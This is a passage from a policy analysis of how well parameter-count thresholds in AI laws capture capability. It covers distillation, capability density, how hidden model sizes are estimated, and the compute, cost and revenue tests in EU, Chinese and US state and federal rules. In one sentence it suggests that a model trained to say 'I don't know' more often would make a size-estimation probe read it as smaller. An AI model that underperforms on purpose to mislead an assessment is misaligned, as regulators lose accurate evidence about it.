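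| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 671 billion total, 37 billion active | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama, distilled | 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning, no teacher | 32 billion | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
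| Llama, distilled | 8 billion | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The distilled 14-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion-parameter model trained without a teacher on every test. A threshold of 20 billion parameters would cover only the weaker of the two. A 100-billion threshold on total parameters would cover R1 but none of its students, including the distilled 32-billion model, which scored about 90% as high as R1.

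The 32-billion-parameter student is nearly as large as its teacher in active parameters, though, so the 7-billion-parameter student is a better test of whether capability fits into a smaller model. It scored about 70% as high as R1 on AIME and 57% as high on LiveCodeBench.

The transfer itself took very little compute. If the samples averaged 10,000 tokens, a little more than R1 used on hard contest problems, generating them and training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. That is roughly 1/1,500 of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train R1's base model. Fewer samples can be enough. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers to 920 old AIME problems. The result outperformed models that other teams had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning. At 10,000 tokens per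 answer, one training pass over that data takes about as much computation as a single A100 GPU can do in two hours.

These figures leave out the student's original training. Training Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the total for R1's base model. A dense 32-billion-parameter model would reach the base model's total after 17 trillion training tokens, fewer than many developers now use. So the small students have much of R1's skill and took a small share of its compute, but the 32-billion-parameter student may have taken as much compute overall as R1.

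### Longer answers in place of parameters

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, separated the effect of reasoning traces from the effect of having a teacher at all. Their teacher, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion total parameters, answered 1.3 million general prompts with its reasoning mode on and again with it off. They then trained students of five sizes on either the answers alone or the answers with traces. The scores are averages on questions without multiple-choice options.

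| Student size | Maths, answers only | Maths, with traces | General, answers only | General, with traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 | 22.4 | 24.9 | 41.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1 | 43.7 | 37.0 | 60.5 |
| 3 billion | 39.9 | 55.4 | 52.2 | 64.7 |
| 7 billion | 45.0 | 66.3 | 56.4 | 70.4 |
| 14 billion | 53.6 | 74.7 | 66.1 | 74.2 |
| Teacher | – | 92.1 | – | 84.4 |

In maths, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on reasoning traces beat a 14-billion-parameter student trained without them, but it wrote much more to do so. Reasoning models' answers were 7 to 15 times as long as those of ordinary models of the same size. When Boizard and colleagues compared students at equal compute to account for this, most of the advantage disappeared. On open-ended maths, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on answers alone matched a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on traces, which took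 1.6 times as much compute to train.

Distillation with traces thus lets a developer replace parameters with computation, much of it done when the model is used. Developers can also shorten the traces so that training takes less computation. *Compress-Distill* (2026) reports that students trained on traces cut to between 9% and 21% of their original length kept up to 96% of the accuracy, though full traces gave the best student at every size.

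### How far students trail their teachers

In both tables, smaller students score lower, and no student matches the teacher. This is the usual pattern, but some students in the study by Busbridge and colleagues had a lower loss than their teachers, and *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025) reports a 1.5-billion-parameter student that outscored its teacher on school mathematics.

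A stronger teacher does not reliably close the gap. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports results for one student distilled separately from three teachers. The student scored 41.6% on competition mathematics before distillation.

| Teacher's score | Student's score afterwards | Share of the teacher's lead recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 60.5 | 56.6 | 80% |
| 62.0 | 43.5 | 9% |
| 71.1 | 49.4 | 26% |

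The weakest teacher produced the best student. This resembles the capacity gap, but the first two teachers were almost equally good, so something besides their strength must also matter. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites earlier findings that small models can struggle to use correct solutions written by much stronger ones. If so, small students will be unable to learn part of each advance in the largest models, at least until developers find a teacher or method that suits them.

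Some of what looks like transfer is the student using its existing abilities more reliably. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) compares a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after distillation. On AIME 2024, distillation raised the share of problems solved on the first try from 4.2% to 12.0%. The original model overtook the distilled one somewhere between 32 and 64 tries per problem, and with 1,024 tries it solved 70.0% of problems while the distilled model solved 53.3%. This makes distillation less alarming as a source of new abilities, at least for tasks where a person can check every attempt.

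### Why facts are harder to shrink than skills

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 questions about facts that can't be deduced, such as the year an obscure institution opened. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of the parameter count explained 91% of the variation in scores. Among sparse models, total parameters predicted scores better than active parameters did. Newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size. On tests of skill, however, capability per parameter has doubled about every three and a half months, according to work Li cites.

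The best evidence that parameter count still limits distilled models is how few facts a small model can store. Li cites other researchers' estimates that models store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. That gives an 8-billion-parameter student room for about 2 to 4 gigabytes of facts, a limit distillation can't raise, and R1 room for 84 times as much.

Tang and Yang tested whether distillation transfers facts. They used tables of random digits as facts, since no model could guess the entries, and taught each student 20 tables. Some teachers knew five more tables. Others could combine the results of several lookups in branching calculations, which the students could not do. After on-policy distillation, students solved 79% of calculations with branching patterns they had never seen, up from under 1%, but recalled the new tables only 13% of the time.

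Size cannot explain that failure, because each teacher was the same size as its student. The usual training objective corrects a student mainly on tokens that it is already likely to write. A student that was never trained on a fact gives the right answer almost no probability, so it gets almost no correction. When Tang and Yang weighted the errors by the teacher's probabilities instead, recall rose from 11% to 54% in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 33% to 94% in a 2-billion-parameter one.

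The results from Li and from Tang and Yang are consistent if size limits how much a model can know in total but not which facts it knows. A developer who wanted a small model to be expert in one dangerous subject could choose a method that transfers facts, and a specialist literature is much smaller than 2 gigabytes. A small model can also use retrieval, which means fetching documents for the model to read. Li cites research showing that retrieval works on obscure facts that models fail to recall. The limit on knowledge therefore matters most for a general assistant working offline, which is not the case that worries legislators most.

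### Narrow gains

A distilled model's best test scores can overstate its overall ability. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B*, a page of scores from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares the 32-billion-parameter student with a closed Anthropic model from October 2024. The student scored 56% on mock AIME problems, against 8% for the Anthropic model. But it scored lower on LiveBench, a broad mix of tasks (46% against 59%), and on a set of games (20% against 33%).

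Distilling a small model on one subject can also weaken its other abilities. Boizard and colleagues trained some students on mathematics alone. At 0.5 billion parameters, a student trained on maths traces scored 8.2 on general open-ended questions, against 31.8 for a student trained only on the answers to the same problems. At 14 billion parameters, the two scored 69.2 and 70.8. Larger students seem able to specialise without losing much general ability.

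In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026), Ghita, Desai and Boier at Nvidia alternated pruning and distillation until a 32-billion-parameter model had 16% of its parameters left, about 5 billion. The smaller model could still sort financial headlines into 35 kinds of event reasonably well, but its scores on general-knowledge tests had collapsed long before it was that small. Training on the teacher's reasoning as well as its labels restored some of the lost knowledge.

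As with Jha's pruned coding model, loss of breadth protects the public only if the harm in question needs breadth.

### Where the size line sits

Distillation weakens thresholds in the tens or hundreds of billions of parameters the most. Distilled models well under such a threshold can reason better than undistilled models above it, and a developer with a teacher model can make one cheaply. A threshold of around one billion parameters is less affected. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), the developers distilled into models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and only the largest scored above chance on GPQA Diamond afterward. The 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 beat chance by only nine points.

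Someone has to build the first model with a given ability before anyone can distil it, and DeepSeek concluded from its own experiments that going beyond human ability may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A size rule could therefore apply to the first model with a dangerous skill and miss the smaller models distilled from it. Parameter count can't be used to identify those models, because a student's count is the same whether its training text came from a teacher or from the web. Legislators who want to cover them need a separate clause, like the one on distilled models that New York removed from its RAISE Act in March 2026, according to Maldonado. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes another option, an adjustment for teacher compute.

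## Released models: how well size predicts capability

The experiments on sparse models, quantization and distillation each changed one or two things and held the rest steady. Companies change nearly everything between releases, so comparing their models can't show which technique made the difference. But laws apply to released models, and past releases show how a size threshold would have sorted them.

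### Capability per parameter since 2023

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined a model's "capability density" as:

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the size a reference model would need to match its benchmark score. To build the reference, Xiao and colleagues trained six small models, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted a curve for how loss falls as size grows. They then used released models to work out which loss corresponds to which score. To get a model's effective size, they convert its score into a loss and that loss into a size, assuming the reference model was trained on 1 trillion tokens.

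Among 29 open base models, the highest density, or capability per parameter, doubled about every 3.3 months. The 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM, for example, matched Mistral 7B four months after Mistral's release, with about 35% of the parameters. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, gives newer figures for 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025. Density doubled every 3.5 months, which is nearly elevenfold growth a year. Taken at face value, this trend means that a capability requiring about 180 billion parameters when Biden signed his executive order required 10 billion by the time Trump revoked it.

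Several choices make that rate uncertain. The largest reference model had under a billion parameters, so any effective size in the tens of billions is an extrapolation. Benchmarks have a maximum score, and near that maximum, a small gain in score produces a huge gain in effective size. Four of the five tests in the first version date from 2020 or 2021, long enough ago for their questions to have leaked into training text. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate changes with the benchmarks and reference models. Some of them work at ModelBest, the company behind MiniCPM.

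The trend is also based only on the densest model at each date, not the typical one. This weakens it as a description of the whole field, but a regulator worried about evasion should care most about what the best small models can do.

The trend does not hold for factual knowledge. If it did, models of a fixed size would have gained about 1.3 points a month on Li's test of obscure facts. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Benjamin and Lawrence reran an earlier version of this analysis in several ways and reached the same result. They call the density study "very suspect" without giving reasons, but point out that it never claimed to cover factual recall.

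Over-training has certainly increased, but it can explain only part of the gain in skills. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. But under the loss formula, even a model with unlimited training needs between a twentieth and a third as many parameters as a compute-optimal model to match it. The gain, a doubling every 3.5 months for 26 months, comes to a factor of about 170. Better data, distillation and other training after the main run must account for most of the difference, unless tuning to the benchmarks does. How much each contributed can't be determined from released models.

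Xiao and colleagues found that pruned and distilled models usually had lower density than the originals, which seems to contradict the distillation experiments. But their study used general tests and came out a month before DeepSeek released the models distilled from R1. Jha's pruned model kept its coding score with half the parameters, so its density on that test roughly doubled, even though it became much worse at general chat. Density therefore depends on which abilities the tests cover, and a legislator worried about one kind of misuse can't learn much from a broad average.

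### Frontier results on a gaming card

Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on one consumer graphics card with the best models of any kind. In August 2025, using Nvidia's RTX 5090, a card that cost under $2,500, it found that the open models trailed by 6 to 12 months. LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. The models in the comparison that fit on the card had at most 33 billion parameters, so a threshold of 100 billion would have exempted all of them.

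Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any frontier AI ability will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. Tencent's 4-billion-parameter Hunyuan model is a likely example in Epoch's data. It scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, one point more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where Claude scored 77%. Picking the top scorer at each date makes the problem worse because it favours the models tuned most heavily for the test.

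Models can also score well on benchmarks without being as useful in practice. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, despite its scores. They judge that by August 2026 two newer Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that generate Anthropic's revenue.

Epoch AI's later measurements cover open models of any size, including many too large for a gaming card. From January to May 2026, the best of them trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on its combined index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was six to seven months on tests of cyber skills in October, and about seven on a test of following furniture-assembly photos. Even with a lag of half a year, the public has access to models with serious abilities.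 Epoch AI reported in the same month that GLM 5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

Size predicts capability to some extent among small models released at about the same time. Epoch's data include nine such models from May to August 2025, with 4 to 32 billion total parameters. The correlation between the logarithm of their size and their GPQA Diamond score is about 0.4. One of them, Mistral Small 3.2, was not trained to write out long reasoning before answering, and leaving it out raises the correlation to about 0.8. This agrees with the scaling experiments, in which size mattered more among models with similar training. However, the sample is small, and some of the models were probably tuned to the test.

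### Sizes that companies keep secret

OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 but not of GPT-4, and the leading American developers now keep their parameter counts private. Epoch's data table has 25 entries for frontier models but gives a parameter count only for GPT-4, at 1.8 trillion. OpenAI has never confirmed that figure.

Outsiders can estimate a model's size from the price and speed of the service, because on the same chips a bigger model generally costs more to run and answers more slowly. Li puts the error at more than a factor of two. Outsiders don't know which chips the provider uses, how many bits it keeps per weight, or how many requests it processes together.

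Li estimates a closed model's size from its score on the test of obscure facts. Among 93 open-weight models of known size, scores rose about 16 points with each tenfold increase in parameters, and Li uses that relationship to convert a score into a size. To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and 86% were within a factor of three. Among the worst misses, the method put Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron at about 490 billion and Meta's 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout at about 18 billion.

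Estimates for the largest closed models are less reliable, because only two of the open models used to fit the line had more than a trillion parameters. Li's first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion. It subtracted a point for each wrong answer, but Benjamin and Lawrence found that its code raised negative totals to zero, although the paper said it did not. This raised the scores of small models, which guess more, so the fitted line of score against size was too flat and overestimated the size of high-scoring models. They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both faults lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li has since dropped the penalty for wrong answers and removed 89 questions, and now puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

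A model's willingness to answer also affects the estimate. The method's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, a drop Li attributes to more frequent refusals. A company that wanted its model to look small could therefore train it to say "I don't know" more often.

Whether these errors matter depends on the legal threshold. Li gives ranges for 33 closed models, all starting above 70 billion parameters, so the method can show that these models exceed 10 billion. But no range starts above 1.7 trillion, so the method can't show that any of them exceeds the 2 trillion in China's draft.

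### Models against the legal lines

The table compares the total parameter counts of ten models with the figure in the EU's recital 98 (1 billion), the lowest reading of the American order's "tens of billions" (10 billion) and the Chinese size test (2 trillion). The percentages are GPQA Diamond scores from Epoch's data, and random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Sign of ability | 1 billion | 10 billion | 2 trillion |
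|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | Older than GPQA | Above | Below | Below |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 7.2 billion | 18% | Above | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 8.2 billion | 61% | Above | Below | Below |
| Phi-3 Medium | 2024 | 14 billion | 33% | Above | Above | Below |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 2025 | 32 billion | 74% | Above | Above | Below |
| Switch Transformer | 2021 | 1.6 trillion | Older than GPQA | Above | Above | Below |
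| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | In the global top ten | Above | Above | Below |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion (unconfirmed) | 31% | Above | Above | Below |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | Over 2 trillion | Does many of the tasks of leading closed models | Above | Above | Above |
| M6-10T | 2021 | 10 trillion | Older than GPQA | Above | Above | Above |

No parameter-count threshold would separate the two models that scored above 60% from the three that scored below 35%. Release date does separate them, since the three weaker models came out in 2023 and 2024 and the two stronger ones in 2025.

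The one-billion-parameter threshold misses few capable models. In the distillation studies, no model below it scored above chance on GPQA Diamond, and none appears in Epoch's data. But the threshold also covers nearly every language model people use, including Mistral 7B, which scored below chance.

The most striking error occurs at the ten-billion-parameter threshold. The 8.2-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek distilled into one of Alibaba's Qwen models, scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on GPQA with roughly 1/220 of the parameters. Part of that gap reflects an unfair comparison, since the small model reasons at length before answering and GPQA came out after OpenAI had trained this version of GPT-4. But Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had also narrowly beaten GPT-4 by June 2024, both on GPQA Diamond (36%) and on LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes between anonymous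 answers.

Among the largest models, similar parameter counts have corresponded to very different capabilities in different years. Google's Switch Transformer, an early sparse model from 2021, has the same 1.6 trillion parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Also in 2021, Alibaba trained M6-10T, a sparse model with 10 trillion parameters, on 512 GPUs in ten days. Even if every GPU had been an A100 running at full speed, the training run would have used about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a quarter of what DeepMind used to train the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. M6-10T has five times as many parameters as the Chinese threshold requires, but it is almost certainly less capable than a good 8-billion-parameter model from 2025.

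### The models that China's size test reaches

荣 and China Money Network (2026) both put two Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, above 2 trillion parameters. 荣 also puts Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above that size. These are press reports, but the dimensions in *GC-MoE K3* support the figure for Kimi K3. The experts in one layer have 29.6 billion parameters, so 68 such layers would hold 2 trillion, and very large models commonly have 60 layers or more.

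The draft's compute test, at 10^26 FLOP, probably misses these models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about 3% of its parameters for each token. At the same share, a model with 2 trillion parameters would use 60 billion, and training it on 36 trillion tokens, roughly the amount Alibaba used for Qwen3, would take about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Later training would have to add roughly seven times that much to reach the threshold. This estimate would be too low if Moonshot or Alibaba had activated a much larger share of the parameters, but reaching 10^26 FLOP with 36 trillion tokens would take about 460 billion active parameters, close to a quarter of the total.

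The size test therefore probably covers capable models that the compute test does not. By Cloutier and colleagues' assessment, Kimi K3 belongs on any list of advanced models, so the size test classifies it correctly.

In practice, the test may apply to very few of them. 荣 expects the draft's exemption for technology that is already public to cover the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, as it covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That would leave only ERNIE 5.0, whose weights Baidu has not published, subject to the test. Outsiders can count the parameters of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but they have to trust Baidu's figure for ERNIE 5.0.

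The size test also misses LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which fall just below its threshold. Trivium China (2026) reports that the delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, in June 2026 after training it entirely on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 trillion parameters would catch both, along with Google's 2021 model.

### The case for keeping a count as a backup

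The best argument for using parameter counts is that anyone can read them from open weights, which don't show how much training a model received. For example, DeepSeek's stated token count doesn't establish whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained with more than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a regulator could not determine this from the published weights.

A regulator could roughly estimate a sparse model's training compute from its active parameter count. Developers usually publish a settings file with the weights that lists the number of experts used per token, from which the active count can be calculated. Huang and colleagues found a median of 1,640 training tokens per active parameter for sparse models. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, that ratio gives about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times the figure from DeepSeek's own token count. An estimate this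 rough can justify asking the developer for records, but it could not support a penalty.

A parameter count also provides information that training compute may not. Li found that total parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual scores among 41 sparse models, compared with 41% for active parameters. The fit is weaker than in experiments where every sparse model had the same training, but the direction is the same. Where the danger comes from specialist knowledge stored in the model itself, a very large total parameter count is a reason to look more closely.

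The main objection to using parameter counts is that anyone who can count a model's weights can also run the model and test it, which gives better evidence of danger. But testing takes longer and experts can dispute the results, whereas two officials who count the same weights by the same convention will get the same number. A closed model's parameter count is no easier to check than its training compute, and inspectors can at least compare the compute figure with data-centre records.

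A parameter count used as a backup should be enough on its own to trigger a light duty, but models below the threshold should still be able to trigger that duty in other ways. The Chinese registration requirement is close to this design. Under such a rule, the developer of a model like M6-10T would have to fill in an unnecessary form. The American definition made size a required condition, so it would have exempted the 8.2-billion-parameter model regardless of its capabilities.

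## What legislators adopted instead: training compute, with cost and revenue tests

In July 2025, the European Commission stopped relying on recital 98's threshold of one billion parameters. Under its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or make images or video from text. California, New York and Illinois also use training compute to define their most advanced models, with a threshold of 10^26 operations and no parameter count.

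### From a billion parameters to 10^23 FLOP

Commission officials concluded that they could not list every capability that makes a model general, and they wanted a test that small companies could easily apply to themselves. Recital 98 combines a billion parameters with a large amount of training data, so a test based on it would have needed two thresholds. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so the Commission could use one threshold instead. It chose 10^23 FLOP because developers typically use about that much to train a one-billion-parameter model on a lot of data.

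The condition on output excludes models trained with a lot of compute for a narrow task, such as playing chess or forecasting the weather. The Commission singled out language because a model that generates it can also use it to store knowledge and to reason. The guidelines allow exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech generates text and is well over the compute threshold, but the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose. A model below the threshold is general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks competently.

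To justify the figure, the Commission published estimates for eight real models without naming them.

| Type | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | At least 1 billion parameters? | Over 10^23 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.6 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 | No | Yes |
| Language | 1 billion | 6.5 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| Image | 1 billion | about 10^23 | Yes | Borderline |
| Language | 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
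| Language | 1.7 billion | 3.7 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| Language | 2.5 billion | 1.8 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| Language | 2.6 billion | 1.5 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes |
| Language | 3.8 billion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Yes | No |

Replacing size with compute switches which side of the threshold the smallest and largest models fall on, probably for the worse. The corrected loss formula from the scaling experiments predicts a loss of 2.27 for the 0.6-billion model and 2.10 for the 3.8-billion one, where lower is better. The small model's size penalty alone (0.43) exceeds the larger model's combined penalties for size and training data (0.28). The formula is far outside its tested range here and ignores differences in data, but the gap is wide. Compute accounts for the small model's 36 trillion training tokens, which a size threshold ignores, but gives them too much weight.

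In its public consultation that spring, the Commission had proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and its list of examples included several models trained with less than 10^23. Universities and research non-profits had trained these models purely for research, so officials decided that they were not typical of the models the Act should cover, removed them from the list and raised the threshold to 10^23 FLOP.

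The new threshold therefore depends on a judgement about which developers are typical. A one-billion-parameter model reaches 10^22 FLOP after training on 1.7 trillion tokens, and 10^23 after 16.7 trillion. Google's Gemma 3 1B, which has the recital's one billion parameters, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. It would have met the first proposal of 10^22 but falls well short of the final threshold of 10^23. Meta's Llama 2 7B has seven times the recital's parameters and also falls short, at 8.4 × 10^22. Leaving these models out matters little because the duties in the lower tier are light.

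### The 10^25 line for systemic risk

The AI Act itself sets the upper-tier threshold at 10^25 FLOP and presumes that a model crossing it belongs in that tier, though the developer can contest this. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it, and can argue in that notice that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The extra duties end if the Commission agrees; otherwise, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

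Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The total for this tier is cumulative, so developers must include the compute for fine-tuning and for generating any private synthetic data (text or other material produced by a model) that they trained on. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Developers may leave out the compute for safety tests, publicly available synthetic data, and failed experiments, even though researchers learn from those failures how to train the next model with less compute.

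### American thresholds and their second tests

Biden's interim reporting test introduced the American figure of 10^26 operations, and in 2024 California's legislators put it into a bill, SB 1047. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares two versions of that bill. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. Under the second test, the bill would still have covered developers' models if better algorithms later let them get the same performance from 10^25 operations.

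Critics objected that the bill would stifle innovation, and legislators replaced the May version's second test, which was meant to catch capable models trained with little compute, with a cost floor. The final version covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations *and* more than $100 million of computing at market prices, to avoid covering models that used a lot of cheap compute. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold.

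The cost floor made no difference in 2024, when 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million, but it would have as prices fell. In its examples, the Commission rates Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, at 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours. The floor would therefore have exempted a model trained with that much compute, however capable, once the price of an H100 fell below about $1.78 an hour.

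Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces the cost floor with a revenue test. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the state laws apply the revenue test only to "large" frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold must still meet the basic duties, such as publishing a report when it releases the model.

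New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a cost floor like SB 1047's. The New York State Senate's published text covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute, as well as models distilled from them if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. The amendments of March 2026 removed the cost floor and the distillation clause. The Senate's published text of the amended act keeps only the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million revenue test. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) still lists a $100 million compute cost for New York, contrary to the amended text. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) traces the change to a deal that replaced much of the act with California's wording. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments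 also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and delayed enforcement until January 2027.

Illinois used the same two numbers in SB 315 and added a yearly audit by an independent third party. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). It combined a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations with revenue tests of $50 million for any frontier developer and $500 million for a large one. In July they introduced a successor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which keeps the compute threshold, although the introduced text misprints it as "10✖26", which is 260. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's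 *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the correct figure, 10^26.

The FRONTIER Act classifies developers by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous three years. A large developer took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion. A very large developer took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Because a company must meet both conditions, a laboratory that spent $5 billion but had no revenue would not count as large.

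The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed that clause at laws such as the three described here. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

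| Text | Training compute | Cost or revenue test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Over 10^23, plus type of output | None | Applies since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| EU, systemic risk | Over 10^25, open to challenge | None | Same |
| California SB 1047, final version | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
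| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for heavier duties | Enforcement from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for heavier duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending for heavier duties | Pending in the House |

### Over-training and sparse models

A developer can get under a parameter threshold, but not a compute threshold, by training a smaller model for longer. In the scaling example, the 30-billion-parameter model that matched a 70-billion-parameter one took 1.5 times as much training compute, so no compute threshold would cover the larger model and exempt the smaller.

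The developer of an over-trained model could also make the reverse trade, saving compute by building a larger model and training it for less time. Meta spent about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP on Llama 3 8B. By the corrected loss formula, a 34-billion-parameter model trained on about 640 billion tokens would reach the same loss with 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth as much, but would need about four times as much computation per token when run. Evading a compute threshold this way makes a model more expensive to run, so developers have a commercial reason not to do it, which gives some protection against evasion. Evading a parameter threshold usually makes a model cheaper to run.

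Training compute for sparse models scales with active parameters, so a regulator that uses compute doesn't have to choose between the total and active counts. Developers still need the right formula, because the guidelines give the simple one, which uses total parameters, only for dense models. Applied to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is sparse, the simple formula would give 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP instead of about 9.4 × 10^24 and put the model over every threshold in the table.

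Even when its compute is counted correctly, a sparse model isn't comparable to a dense model with the same total. In experiments by Ludziejewski and colleagues, a dense model needed 2.9 times the compute of the best sparse one to reach the same loss. A compute threshold that legislators set with dense models in mind therefore exempts stronger sparse models, and every other improvement in training methods has the same effect. SB 1047's discarded second test addressed this problem directly, but developers would have had to predict performance.

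### Quantization and pruning

Quantizing a finished model doesn't change its training compute, so a developer can't use it to avoid the rules. Pruning doesn't help either, because when a developer starts from existing weights, the Commission includes the compute used to train them. Jha's pruned coding model has about half the parameters of Alibaba's original, but all of the original's training compute still counts.

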